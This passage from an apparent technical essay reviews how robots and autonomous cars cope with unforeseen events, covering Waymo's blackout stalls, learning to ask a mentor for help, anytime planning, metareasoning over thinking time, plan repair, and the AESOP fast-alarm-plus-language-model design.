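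Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their remote helpers. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation, published three days after the blackout, fits a badly managed queue best, though a shortage of staff could also have made the queue long. The explanation gives no figures for the number of requests, the number of stalled cars or the length of the delays, so nobody outside the company can compare the 7,000 successful crossings with the failures.

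Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It had already trained more than 25,000 first responders, and it promised to improve that training and its emergency procedures.

Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Koopman worried more about an earthquake, which could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads when rescuers most needed to use them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports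 that Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also called for additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

The criticism seems fair. Cummings pointed out that California often loses power, and Waymo could have calculated beforehand whether it had enough operators. But the confirmation requests were a reasonable precaution for each individual car. A human check at a dark intersection probably prevents some crashes, and removing it leaves more of the decision to the car's software.

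### Events that hit a whole fleet at once

Remote assistance works well when cars need help at different times. If the 1,000 cars in the hypothetical fleet asked for help independently, more than 20 would need it at once only about one six-thousandth of the time. That estimate does not apply during a blackout, a flood or a faulty software update, because each of these increases requests from every car in the area.

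The same event can also disrupt the help. An earthquake may cut the mobile network, block the roads that recovery crews need and keep operators away from their desks. Smith noted that some robotaxis in the images from San Francisco were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival may then be useless, because the car with the first request in the queue cannot move until the car with the fifth does.

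Designers therefore have to test a fallback on the whole fleet as well as on a single car, because a hundred cars stopped on the same evacuation route could be disastrous, even if one stopped on a wide street is only a nuisance. If a car is likely to wait for an answer, it could pull over before requesting help, where the road allows. It also needs a response that works without the network, in case no answer arrives.

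Some questions also have the same answer for every car. A person who confirms that a district has lost power can answer hundreds of requests at once, which is roughly what Waymo's update was meant to achieve. But a wrong answer would then reach hundreds of cars too. It would be safer to tell the cars that the power is out and let each one check whether its own intersection is clear.

### What theory shows about asking for help

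*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a machine can learn to avoid irreparable mistakes while needing less and less help. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every option and learn from the results, which fails if one option is irreparable, such as driving off a cliff. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has one chance to choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to none, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

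In the 2024 model, the agent receives an input at each time step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's probability of survival is the product of these payoffs. An agent whose actions are each 99.9% safe therefore has an average payoff of 0.999 but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues define the agent's "regret" as the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's.

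The agent never observes the payoffs, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, μ gives the payoff of an action, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L is a constant. If two inputs are close, using the mentor's action for one in response to the other lowers the payoff only slightly.

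The first result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the agent almost certainly fails to survive even though the mentor does.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked. For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

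The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One such class, as long as the inputs are not too concentrated, contains all the rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", for different values of c. The algorithm has two parts:

1. It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with the answers.
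2. At other times, it picks a candidate according to the weights and looks at the action that this candidate proposes. If the mentor has never chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent asks for help. Otherwise, it acts.

The first part makes mistakes rare, and the second limits how large each one can be. Plaut and colleagues proved that total regret and the share of steps on which the system asks for help then both approach zero as the number of steps T grows. This proof supports the common-sense policy of acting normally in familiar situations and asking for help in unfamiliar ones.

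However, the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Ignoring slowly changing factors, the bound on the share of questions shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions of the input. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 trillion times as many with ten, and even ten dimensions are few for describing a street. These are worst-case bounds, so a real machine might learn much faster.

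The algorithm's running time is another obstacle, because it is at least the number of candidate policies multiplied by the number of steps. For a million steps and one input dimension, a policy class with a complexity (VC dimension) of 5 may need up to about 10²⁸ candidates. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists, and Plaut does not intend a later version of the algorithm for practical use.

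Several assumptions are also hard to meet on a road. The mentor has to be nearly always safe. It also has to answer before the agent acts, which did not happen in San Francisco. The mentor's policy depends only on the input that the agent also receives, so a remote helper with the same camera image cannot tell lava from rock either. Finally, the agent has to measure similarity between situations perfectly. Plaut calls this unrealistic, and the many false alarms and missed failures of novelty detectors support that view.

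An experiment that Plaut describes shows how much depends on this measurement. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask an expert for help. Some sophisticated novelty detectors were no better than chance at identifying when to ask. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, which worked because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin. This method would be much less useful if touching the wrong wall were fatal.

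Later work by Plaut and colleagues extended the positive result to environments where actions have lasting effects and the agent can never start again, but the agent still needs a mentor. For machines without one, Liaw and Plaut (2026) model an agent that can abstain in unfamiliar situations by following a safe fallback. In this model, abstaining always gives a reward of zero, while acting may give a positive reward or do great harm, and an agent that abstains never learns what acting would have done. A constant value of zero suits a delivery robot waiting on a wide pavement, but not an aircraft running low on fuel or a car stopped in front of a fire station.

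## Planning against a deadline

A fallback response can keep a machine out of danger for a while, but the machine usually needs a plan that fits its new situation eventually. A better plan takes longer to compute, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. Someone therefore has to decide how long the machine should plan before it acts, or give it a way to set that time itself.

### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

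*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The robot has to classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to be right. If the belt speeds up or several objects arrive together, the robot has less time for each.

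A classification program that always takes three seconds is useless to a robot that has only two. Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that returns an answer whenever the robot stops it and gives predictably better answers the longer it runs. The robot must also be able to pause and resume the procedure without losing much time.

A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time. The profile of the three-second program is zero until three seconds and then jumps to its full value. Most anytime algorithms have diminishing returns instead. An example is

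Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2)

where t is the running time in seconds. The quality is 0.39 after one second, 0.63 after two and 0.86 after four. Engineers can estimate such a curve by running the algorithm on many sample problems. An unanticipated event may pose a problem unlike the samples, in which case the curve may be wrong.

With several objects on the belt, the robot also has to divide its thinking time between them. Dean and Boddy's method for profiles with diminishing returns works backwards from the last deadline:

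1. The time after the second-last deadline can only help the last object, so that object gets all of it.
2. The scheduler then moves back to the period before the second-last deadline, and that object becomes a candidate too.
3. It cuts the period into short slices and gives each slice to the candidate whose expected quality would rise fastest.
4. It repeats this for earlier deadlines until it reaches the present.

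Suppose one object reaches the end of the belt in four seconds and another in five, and both have the profile above. A robot that deals with them in order spends four seconds on the first and one on the second, for an average quality of 0.63. Dean and Boddy's method gives each object two and a half seconds, which raises the average to 0.71.

The method works only if the robot knows which events are coming and when, and has a decision procedure for each type. It has no procedure for an unanticipated event, so it has to fall back on a general planner. Dean and Boddy also assume that the robot's responses do not affect each other, and they admit that the analysis gets complicated without this assumption.

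Most machines also run several algorithms in a chain, such as perception followed by planning. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to control such combinations. If perception and planning both have the profile above, and the quality of the final plan is the product of their qualities, a machine with four seconds should spend two on each. This gives a quality of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for one second of perception and three of planning, because poor perception limits how useful the extra planning can be.

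### A planner that improves its own path

*ARA*, by Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, presents an anytime version of A\*, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost path across a map. For each cell of the map, A\* records g, the cost of the best path found so far from the start to that cell, and h, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal that is never too high. It repeatedly "expands" the cell with the lowest g + h, which means it updates the costs of the neighbouring cells.

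To get a path sooner, the planner can use g + ε × h instead, with ε greater than 1. The search then heads more directly for the goal and usually expands fewer cells. The path may not be optimal, but its g value at the goal is at most ε times that of an optimal path.

ARA\* starts with a high ε and lowers it in steps, publishing a path after each search. It keeps a list of cells whose cost has fallen since it last expanded them, because these are the only cells whose neighbours may have outdated costs. The next search starts from this list and reuses everything else. On a small grid with obstacles, the successive searches went as follows:

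| ε | Path costs at most | Cells ARA\* expanded | Cells a search from scratch expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 times the minimum | 13 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 times the minimum | 1 | 15 |
| 1.0 | The minimum | 9 | 20 |

ARA\* expanded 23 cells in total, compared with 48 for three separate searches. A planner that searched directly for the optimal path would have expanded 20, so ARA\* needed only three more expansions to provide a usable path early.

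Likhachev and colleagues also tested the planner on an outdoor robot in an area of about 91 by 94 metres. The planner accounted for the robot's position, direction and speed, which gave more than 20 million possible states. It produced its first path in 0.56 seconds, while a search for the best path took 11.2 seconds. Twenty-five seconds after receiving its goal, the robot using ARA\* had travelled much further than one that waited for the best path, which was still near the start. By then, the ARA\* plan was also optimal.

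An anytime planner has nothing to return until it finds its first path. ARA\* limits this delay by expanding each state at most once in its first search, but on a large map the limit can be far longer than an emergency allows, so the machine needs a fallback response in the meantime. The guarantee about path cost also applies only to the planner's map, which may be wrong.

### What another second of thought is worth

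An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment, but it does not determine when it should. Eric Horvitz studied this question in the late 1980s, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a general answer in 1991. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the machine's choice of action, minus the cost of the delay:

value = (expected utility of the action chosen after computing) − (expected utility of the best action now) − (cost of delay)

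A computation has no value unless it might change what the machine does. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The left has an 80% chance of being clear, and passing there is worth 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked. The right is certainly passable but rougher, so passing there is worth 0.6. Without checking, the car should go left, for an expected utility of 0.8. If it checks the left first, it goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The check therefore adds 0.12. If each second of delay reduces utility by 0.1, the check is worth making only if it takes less than 1.2 seconds. If passing on the right were worth 0, the car would gain nothing by switching sides, so even an instant check would have no value.

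The same reasoning gives a stopping time for an anytime algorithm. With the profile Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2) and a delay cost of 0.1 per second, the net value after t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/2) − 0.1 × t

Thinking is worthwhile as long as quality rises faster than the penalty for delay, which grows by 0.1 per second. Quality rises at a rate of 0.5 × e^(−t/2) per second, which falls to 0.1 when t = 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2 seconds. At that point the quality is 0.8, the delay penalty is 0.32 and the net value is about 0.48.

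A processor twice as fast has the profile 1 − e^(−t). The best stopping time falls to about 2.3 seconds and the net value rises to about 0.67. The faster machine both reaches a better answer (0.9 instead of 0.8) and acts sooner. If delay reduces the value by 0.5 per second or more, the slower machine should immediately use whatever response it has ready.

A constant penalty per second of planning is a better model for a robot that is late for a delivery than for a car heading toward a pedestrian. For the car, the penalty for delay is small until the last moment at which it can still stop, then very large for the next tenth of a second. The planner therefore needs an estimate of when the penalty will jump, which the switching boundaries in the Simplex architecture can provide.

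### Estimating that value cheaply

Metareasoning, or reasoning about how to use computation, also takes time. A machine with ten possible computations and time to run five has 100,000 possible sequences. To find the best one, it would have to predict the results of every computation and how each result would affect the later ones.

Bounded optimality avoids this work by leaving the choice to the designer, but a designer who wants the machine to adjust its thinking time as it runs has to use approximations.

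Russell and Wefald's main approximation values each computation as if the machine would act immediately afterwards. With ten possible computations, the machine compares ten values instead of 100,000 sequences, but it can miss computations that are useful only together. Suppose a robot has a safe route worth 0.7 and a shortcut over two bridges, worth 1 if both are open and 0 otherwise. Each bridge has a 60% chance of being open. If the robot checks one bridge and finds it open, the shortcut is still worth only 0.6 on average, so the robot takes the safe route anyway. A single check therefore seems useless. But checking both bridges gives a 36% chance of gaining 0.3, an average gain of 0.108. If each check reduces the outcome's value by 0.02, checking both is clearly worthwhile, but a robot that looks only one computation ahead checks neither.

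Another approximation is to measure performance profiles beforehand and store a stopping rule based on them. Applying the rule takes almost no time during operation, but it will be a poor rule if the profiles are inaccurate.

A newer option is to train a small neural network to choose the thinking time. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, did this for games that keep running while the computer plans. Their agent has three parts:

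- a reflex network that proposes a move in about two milliseconds
- a slower planner that searches through possible sequences of moves and generally finds better ones the longer it runs
- a gate, a small network that looks at the game and chooses how many frames the planner may use

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate could choose between one and four frames of planning, each about a ninth of a second long. The reflex network kept playing while the planner ran. The planner accounted for these reflex moves by searching for a good move from the position the game would have reached by the time planning ended. In two board games, the position did not change during planning, but each player had a limited total thinking time.

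| Game | Best fixed thinking time | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

These are average scores over 100 games. In the first three games the planner did the same amount of search per frame in both columns, so the improvement came from when the agent planned longer, not from more computation overall. An agent that chose its planning time at random did worse than every fixed setting.

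The gate's choices show that some dangerous situations call for longer planning and others for an immediate response. In Tetris, it allowed the most planning time on crowded boards, where a badly placed piece does serious harm. In Pac-Man, it responded immediately when a ghost was close and allowed all four frames for planning only when the nearest ghost was far away. A crowded board makes the decision difficult, but a nearby ghost leaves no time to work through the difficulty. A system has to distinguish between these two kinds of danger to choose its planning time well.

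The trained gate's scores were also close to those in simulation when the game and the planner ran on separate processors. But the planner had a perfect simulator of each game, and Muppidi and colleagues tested the gate on the same games they used to train it. The results are good evidence that adjusting thinking time helps in familiar situations, though they provide almost no evidence about unfamiliar ones, where both the gate's decisions and the planner's simulator could be wrong.

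*Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) applies adaptive computation budgets to real-time robot control, and *When to Plan* (2026) has a machine learn to choose between reacting and planning.

### Language models that think while the world moves

Thinking time is a particular problem for agents that use large language models, because these models reason by producing text. A model that produces 100 words per second needs 20 seconds to write 2,000 words of reasoning, during which a car at 45 mph travels 400 metres.

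*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that developers usually train reasoning models in environments that don't change while the model reasons. This works for writing software and most computer tasks, where little changes until the model acts. In a real-time environment, the model's action takes effect in whatever situation exists when the reasoning ends.

Many methods already limit how much a language model thinks about each question. Muppidi and colleagues point out that these methods treat extra thinking as an expense, such as the price of the computation. In a changing environment, the problem also changes while the model thinks, so an answer that was right for the original question may be wrong by the time it arrives.

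*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tests language models in Freeway, Snake and the cooking game Overcooked, all of which keep running while the model reasons. A reactive agent gets a small reasoning budget and answers quickly, while a planning agent reasons at length. AgileThinker, which combines the two, consistently beat agents that used only one kind of reasoning as the games got harder and the time pressure rose. This matches the results with the gate and the reflex network, although the planners are very different.

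A robot can also plan later steps while it carries out the current one, as the agent described in *PACE* (2026) does. If a movement takes five seconds and planning the next one takes three, this shortens the cycle from eight seconds to five. Dean and Boddy ran planning and acting at the same time on separate processors in 1988, and CIRCA later did so too, although *PACE* presents thinking during action as a break with earlier practice in robotics. The saving depends on the current movement going as expected, because a plan for pouring coffee is useless if the robot drops the cup.

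More computation sometimes brings only a modest improvement, as when Sun and colleagues gave their failure detector a larger and much slower model. A delay of several seconds is acceptable for a robot putting away dishes, but an answer that late is usually useless to a car on a motorway.

### Keeping a plan and reopening it

A machine also saves computation by not reconsidering its plan every time something changes. In 1988, the philosopher Michael Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design in which existing plans limit which options the machine evaluates. A filter checks whether each new option is compatible with the current plan. The machine evaluates the compatible options and normally discards the rest.

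Suppose a hospital robot is taking medicine to the fourth floor. A request to collect a parcel on the fourth floor passes the filter, but a request to go immediately to another building does not. The filter is useful because checking compatibility is much quicker than comparing two plans. If the robot meets 50 options a minute and takes two seconds to weigh each, it would need 100 seconds of computation per minute. Checking each option for compatibility first, at a hundredth of a second each, reduces this to half a second plus the time to weigh the few that pass.

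A strict filter would make the robot ignore a fire. Bratman, Israel and Pollack therefore added an override, a second quick test that lets some incompatible options through if they seem urgent or valuable enough. A sensitive override makes the robot cautious, so it often stops to think and then keeps its old plan. If the override is insensitive, the robot is bold and wastes less time, but it misses some good reasons to change plans. Missing one is not always a mistake, because the time spent reconsidering could have outweighed the benefit of a better plan.

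How well a system handles unanticipated events depends heavily on how designers write the override. A list of specific triggers, such as smoke and fire alarms, omits events the designers didn't anticipate. A broad trigger such as "possible danger" covers more, but it depends on a detector that may produce many false alarms.

In 1990, Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world, Tileworld, to study these settings. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while holes and obstacles randomly appear and disappear. Researchers can adjust how fast the world changes and how readily the agent reconsiders. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the environment.

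David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 in a simpler version where the agent only had to reach the holes. They measured the share of the available points that each agent earned. Bold agents finished every plan before making a new one, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones wasted time on replanning. As it changed faster, cautious agents tended to overtake them. Agents that also reconsidered when their target disappeared did better than those that didn't.

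A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent takes one step per second, making a plan takes a tenth of a second, and the nearest target is always ten steps away. If a target disappears, the agent has to start again with another one. The average number of seconds per target is then:

| Agent | 1% of targets disappear per second | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes every plan | 11.2 | 17.0 | 96 |
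| Replans after every step | 11.7 | 15.2 | 54 |
| Replans only when its target disappears | 10.7 | 13.6 | 43 |

The bold agent does slightly better than the cautious one in the slow world and much worse in the fast one. But if making a plan takes a full second, the cautious agent needs roughly two to four times as long as the bold one at all three rates of change. So caution is better in a fast-changing world only if replanning is quick.

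The third agent does best throughout because it checks for the one change that matters and otherwise keeps its plan. This approach is harder to use in the real world, where designers may not know which changes matter. For example, a robot that checks only whether its target still exists will not detect that the floor in front of it has collapsed.

Some commitments have reasons other than saving computation. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulate an autonomous ship that has urgent orders to return to port. It learns that a sailor has fallen overboard, turns back and searches while its fuel runs down. A program that only weighs the rescue against the orders will sometimes abandon a sailor it has already spotted, which most people would find unacceptable. The paper compares this program with a rule that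 lets the ship give up the search when fuel runs low, but never after it has spotted the sailor. Over 1,000 simulated cases, the ship completed nearly as many rescues and returns with the rule as with the best-tuned weighing. The rule also settles in advance whether to abandon a spotted sailor, so the ship doesn't have to reconsider this when time is short.

### Repairing a plan

A machine that reconsiders its plan can repair it instead of starting over. *Anytime Replanning Using Local Subplan Replacement* (Ferrer, 2002) describes a planner that first makes a quick repair around the failed step. The repaired plan reaches all its goals but may be inefficient. If time remains, the planner replaces short stretches around the repair with better ones, then does the same for progressively longer stretches. The robot can start moving as soon as the first repair is ready.

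However, Ferrer cites a proof by Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler that reusing an old plan can be as hard as planning from scratch in the worst case. The quick first repair is possible only for problems where some valid plan is easy to find, as in the blocks world.

*Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments* (Harris, 2015) applies plan repair to underwater vehicles that spend months at sea. The exact amount of battery power each task will use is unpredictable, and every computation drains the same battery. Before the mission, Harris's software computes a main plan and a collection of fragments, each of which achieves one extra goal. If the battery is fuller than expected during the mission, the software inserts a fragment. If the chance of completing the mission falls below a limit the operators set, the software removes a low-priority goal.

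On average, the modified plans achieved 93.2% as much reward per unit of battery as those of OPTIC, a leading planner that can choose among goals when it lacks the resources for all of them. They also stay closer to the plan that the operators approved, which matters because expert operators in a survey were most concerned about not knowing what the vehicle would do. The method handles unexpected battery use well because its designers anticipated it and prepared fragments for it, but it has no fragments for other surprises, such as a fishing net.

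### Which events deserve a stored reaction

Preparation before a mission saves time during it, but memory and planning time are limited. Dabija (1993), in *Deciding Whether to Plan to React*, proposes a way to choose what to prepare. The planner looks at the contingencies that could occur at each point in its plan and considers how likely each one is, how serious it would be, and how quickly the machine would have to respond. The examples in this table are only illustrations:

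| Contingency | Preparation | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, with an elaborate response | A separate branch in the plan | The main road is jammed, as on most mornings |
| Less likely, but disastrous without a fast response | A stored reaction | A tyre bursts |
| Not very likely, with time to think | None; the car replans if it happens | The car park at the destination is full |
| Extremely unlikely or harmless | None | A shop on the route has closed |

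A stored reaction has to stabilise the situation so that the machine has time to make a new plan, but it does not have to achieve the original goal. As with CIRCA's stored contingency plans, a longer list of reactions takes longer to search, which limits how many contingencies can be covered at the same point in the plan.

Dabija tested the approach on driving, anaesthesia and intensive care, using estimates from experts in these fields, and reports that it improved response time, reliability and resource use. The method still chooses only among contingencies that somebody has listed. If an event is not on the list, the machine has to replan, like the car that found the car park full, even if it has as little time as the car with the burst tyre.

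### Inventing an emergency response within two seconds

A machine without a stored reaction could search for one during the emergency. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that searches for actions that make the situation more familiar, on the assumption that familiar situations are safer than unfamiliar ones. The method does not need to identify the danger.

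1. Before the car drives, a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary camera images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly.
2. During the drive, the software fits a curve to the last 15 reconstruction errors and extends it seven time steps ahead. If the predicted errors stay above a threshold, it declares an emergency.
3. It then takes control for 30 time steps, which last less than two seconds in total. At each step it chooses a combination of steering, throttle and brake.
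4. After each step, it measures how fast the error is rising. A statistical model uses these measurements to estimate which action would slow the rise most, and how uncertain each estimate is.
5. For the first few steps, it also tries actions with uncertain effects. After that, it uses the most promising ones.

Maguire and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with nine obstacles that were new to the network, including a vending machine, a motorcycle and a street sign. At 20 km/h, the car avoided 71% of collisions, compared with 24% when it took random actions and none when it drove on. At 30 km/h, when the experimenters triggered the response by hand, it avoided 68.8%, compared with 25% for random actions. The success rate in individual scenarios ranged from 25% to 90%, and curved roads were the hardest.

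Random actions are a weak comparison, however. The software detected obstacles from about 8 metres away on average. A car at 20 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 2.6 metres, so a stored rule to brake hard would probably have prevented most of the collisions at that speed. Maguire and colleagues showed that reducing unfamiliarity can guide a machine towards sensible actions, but they did not set out to build the best obstacle avoidance, and their result does not show that improvising works better than a prepared response.

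Familiarity is also an imperfect measure of safety. In some runs the error fell sharply because the car had turned and the obstacle was no longer in view. That worked because the next lane was empty, but a car could also reduce its error by turning towards familiar-looking pavement with people on it. The method also has to try actions to learn their effects, which is dangerous if a wrong action can't be undone.

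An improvised response could be more useful when the prepared one fails, for example if the brakes have stopped working. A sensible approach would be to try the prepared response first and improvise only if measurements show that it is not helping.

### Eight requirements for unfamiliar events

Wray and colleagues ask what a complete solution would have to do in situations outside a machine's design scope. They list eight requirements:

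1. The machine should usually survive in places where one failure can destroy it, so it cannot rely on learning from repeated failures.
2. It must act even though it cannot undo its actions or recover lost time and resources.
3. It must handle long, complex tasks with many objectives, some of which may conflict.
4. It must cope with sensors that reveal only part of the situation.
5. It must learn new strategies and change old ones, because the world does not stay the same.
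6. It must adapt at any timescale, reacting quickly when necessary and thinking longer when that is better.
7. It must deal with a new situation at the first encounter, without practice, and keep pursuing its task.
8. It must improve after only a few similar encounters.

They find that no existing method meets all eight requirements. Long deliberation can be too slow to meet the sixth. A fixed fallback, such as a drone's return to base, abandons the task and does not improve with experience. Methods that steer the machine back to familiar situations may fail if it cannot reach one. Methods that identify the type of novelty before choosing a response come closer, but they choose the same response whether the machine has an hour or a second to respond.

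In another common combination, a robot tries to replan for a fixed time and uses a fallback if it has not found a plan. Wray and colleagues consider this close to a solution but object to the fixed time limit, because it may not suit the situation. With a two-second limit, the fallback starts too late if a child runs into the road one second ahead of a car. If the car is parked in front of a fallen tree, it stops replanning after two seconds although it could safely keep planning for a minute. The value of computation supports the same objection, since the best time to stop depends on how harmful a delay would be.

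The proposed alternative draws on appraisal theory, a psychological account of how emotions arise. According to the theory, people quickly assess a situation on a few general dimensions before they understand it in detail. These include how new and urgent it is, whether it helps or harms their goals, and how much control they have over it. For example, an unexpected event that people cannot control may cause relief if it helps their goals and fear if it harms them.

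Wray and colleagues are interested in using such appraisals to choose how a machine thinks, and the machine would not need emotions for this. Separate processes would produce the appraisals alongside normal planning, and metareasoning would then use them to select a strategy. If a situation is new, urgent and threatening, the machine might take a fast action that seems safe. If it is new but neither urgent nor threatening, the machine might gather information and plan carefully. Afterwards, it could analyse what happened and prepare for similar situations.

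The paper presents no implementation. It supports its hypothesis that appraisals could satisfy all eight requirements with about a sentence of reasoning for each. The hypothesis also relies on the observation that adults handle unfamiliar situations well, which is generally true but has many exceptions on the roads.

Some appraisals look feasible with current methods. A car can estimate urgency without knowing what an object is. Something 30 metres away that approaches at 10 metres per second will arrive in three seconds. The car can estimate how much control it has by calculating whether it can still brake or swerve in time. The gate that Muppidi and colleagues trained already does something similar in a few games. It sets the thinking time based on the state of the game and the planner's estimate of how well it is doing.

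Other appraisals are much harder. Novelty detectors still produce many false alarms, and judging whether an event harms a machine's goals requires some knowledge of the event. Urgency is also hard to judge when the danger is not a visible approaching object. A car that stops on a beach road after an earthquake may detect no movement and estimate that it has plenty of time, even though a tsunami is coming.

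Wray and colleagues do not specify which strategy suits each combination of appraisals. They expect machines to learn this, and a key test for them is whether what a machine learns in one field works in another. If it did, a car could practise choosing how long to plan in many ordinary situations and then apply that skill in one that nobody foresaw. This will be difficult to test because researchers first need a way to generate situations the machine was not designed to handle.

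## General knowledge and learning during operation

More time to plan does not help a machine that lacks the relevant knowledge. If a car's world model does not include tsunamis, another minute of planning will not lead it to make a U-turn away from one. The car may be able to get the missing knowledge from a large pretrained model. Otherwise it has to learn from the event itself.

### Knowledge the designers never wrote down

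A large language model learns from text on almost every subject people write about, and a vision-language model also learns from images. Both contain some knowledge of tsunamis, lava and police traffic breaks, even if the designers of a particular car never considered these events. The car's software can send the model a description or picture of the scene and request the best response.

General knowledge can make up for features the designers left out. A vision-language model may recognise tyre tracks on a snowy road even if the lane-following program has no code for them. General knowledge can also help a little when the camera image does not distinguish lava from rock. A model that also receives the car's location could advise against driving onto any dark surface near an active volcano.

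The main disadvantage is delay, because the machine keeps moving while the model reasons. *ARC* (2026), a method for adding reasoning to robot control, addresses this with written instructions to the slow model. They state that the robot makes many movements between the model's observations of the scene, so the model's previous answer is "very likely stale". They also state that the model must never tell the robot to reach for an object it already holds.

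### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a system around this delay. They called it AESOP, after the author of the fable about the tortoise and the hare. It works as follows:

1. Before operation, a small language model converts descriptions of ordinary scenes into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The software stores them.
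2. During operation, the software computes the embedding of the current scene and compares it with the stored ones.
3. If the scene is too unlike all of them, the software raises an alarm and sends a description of the scene to a large language model.
4. The large model decides whether the robot can carry on or should use one of its fallbacks, such as landing in a field.
5. Until the answer arrives, a controller keeps those fallbacks within reach.

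The simplest version of the score in step 2 is

s = −max cos(e, eᵢ)

where e is the embedding of the current scene, the eᵢ are the stored embeddings, and cos is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. The threshold lets 95% of ordinary scenes pass. Because the check works on meaning, it can detect unusual combinations of ordinary things, such as a traffic light on a lorry.

The controller plans one normal path and one path to each fallback. Let K be the longest time, in seconds, that the large model may take to answer. The fallback paths must be identical for the first K seconds, and the robot's next movement must suit both the normal path and the fallback paths. After an alarm, the robot follows the shared stretch, so every fallback is still available when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues proved that this works as long as the controller predicts the robot's movements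 correctly and the answer never takes longer than K seconds.

In practice, the robot usually slows down while it waits for an answer. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and plans to stop in a lay-by 70 metres ahead as its fallback. To be sure it can still stop there, it has to slow to about 35 mph if the answer takes 3.1 seconds, and to about 5 mph if it takes 18.9 seconds.

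These are the average response times Sinha and colleagues measured from a drone's onboard computer for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with both models reasoning step by step. The fast part took far less time: 0.025 seconds to detect objects, 0.028 seconds to compute the embedding, and 0.023 seconds to plan the paths.

### What the drone tests measured

In 500 simulated scenarios, a package-carrying drone with AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after it detected the danger reached it in 15%.

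This result is strong evidence for planning around the model's response delay. But the simulation assumed the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, less than half the time GPT-3.5 later took on average. The success rate also measures only whether the drone reached the fallback the model chose, not whether that choice was right.

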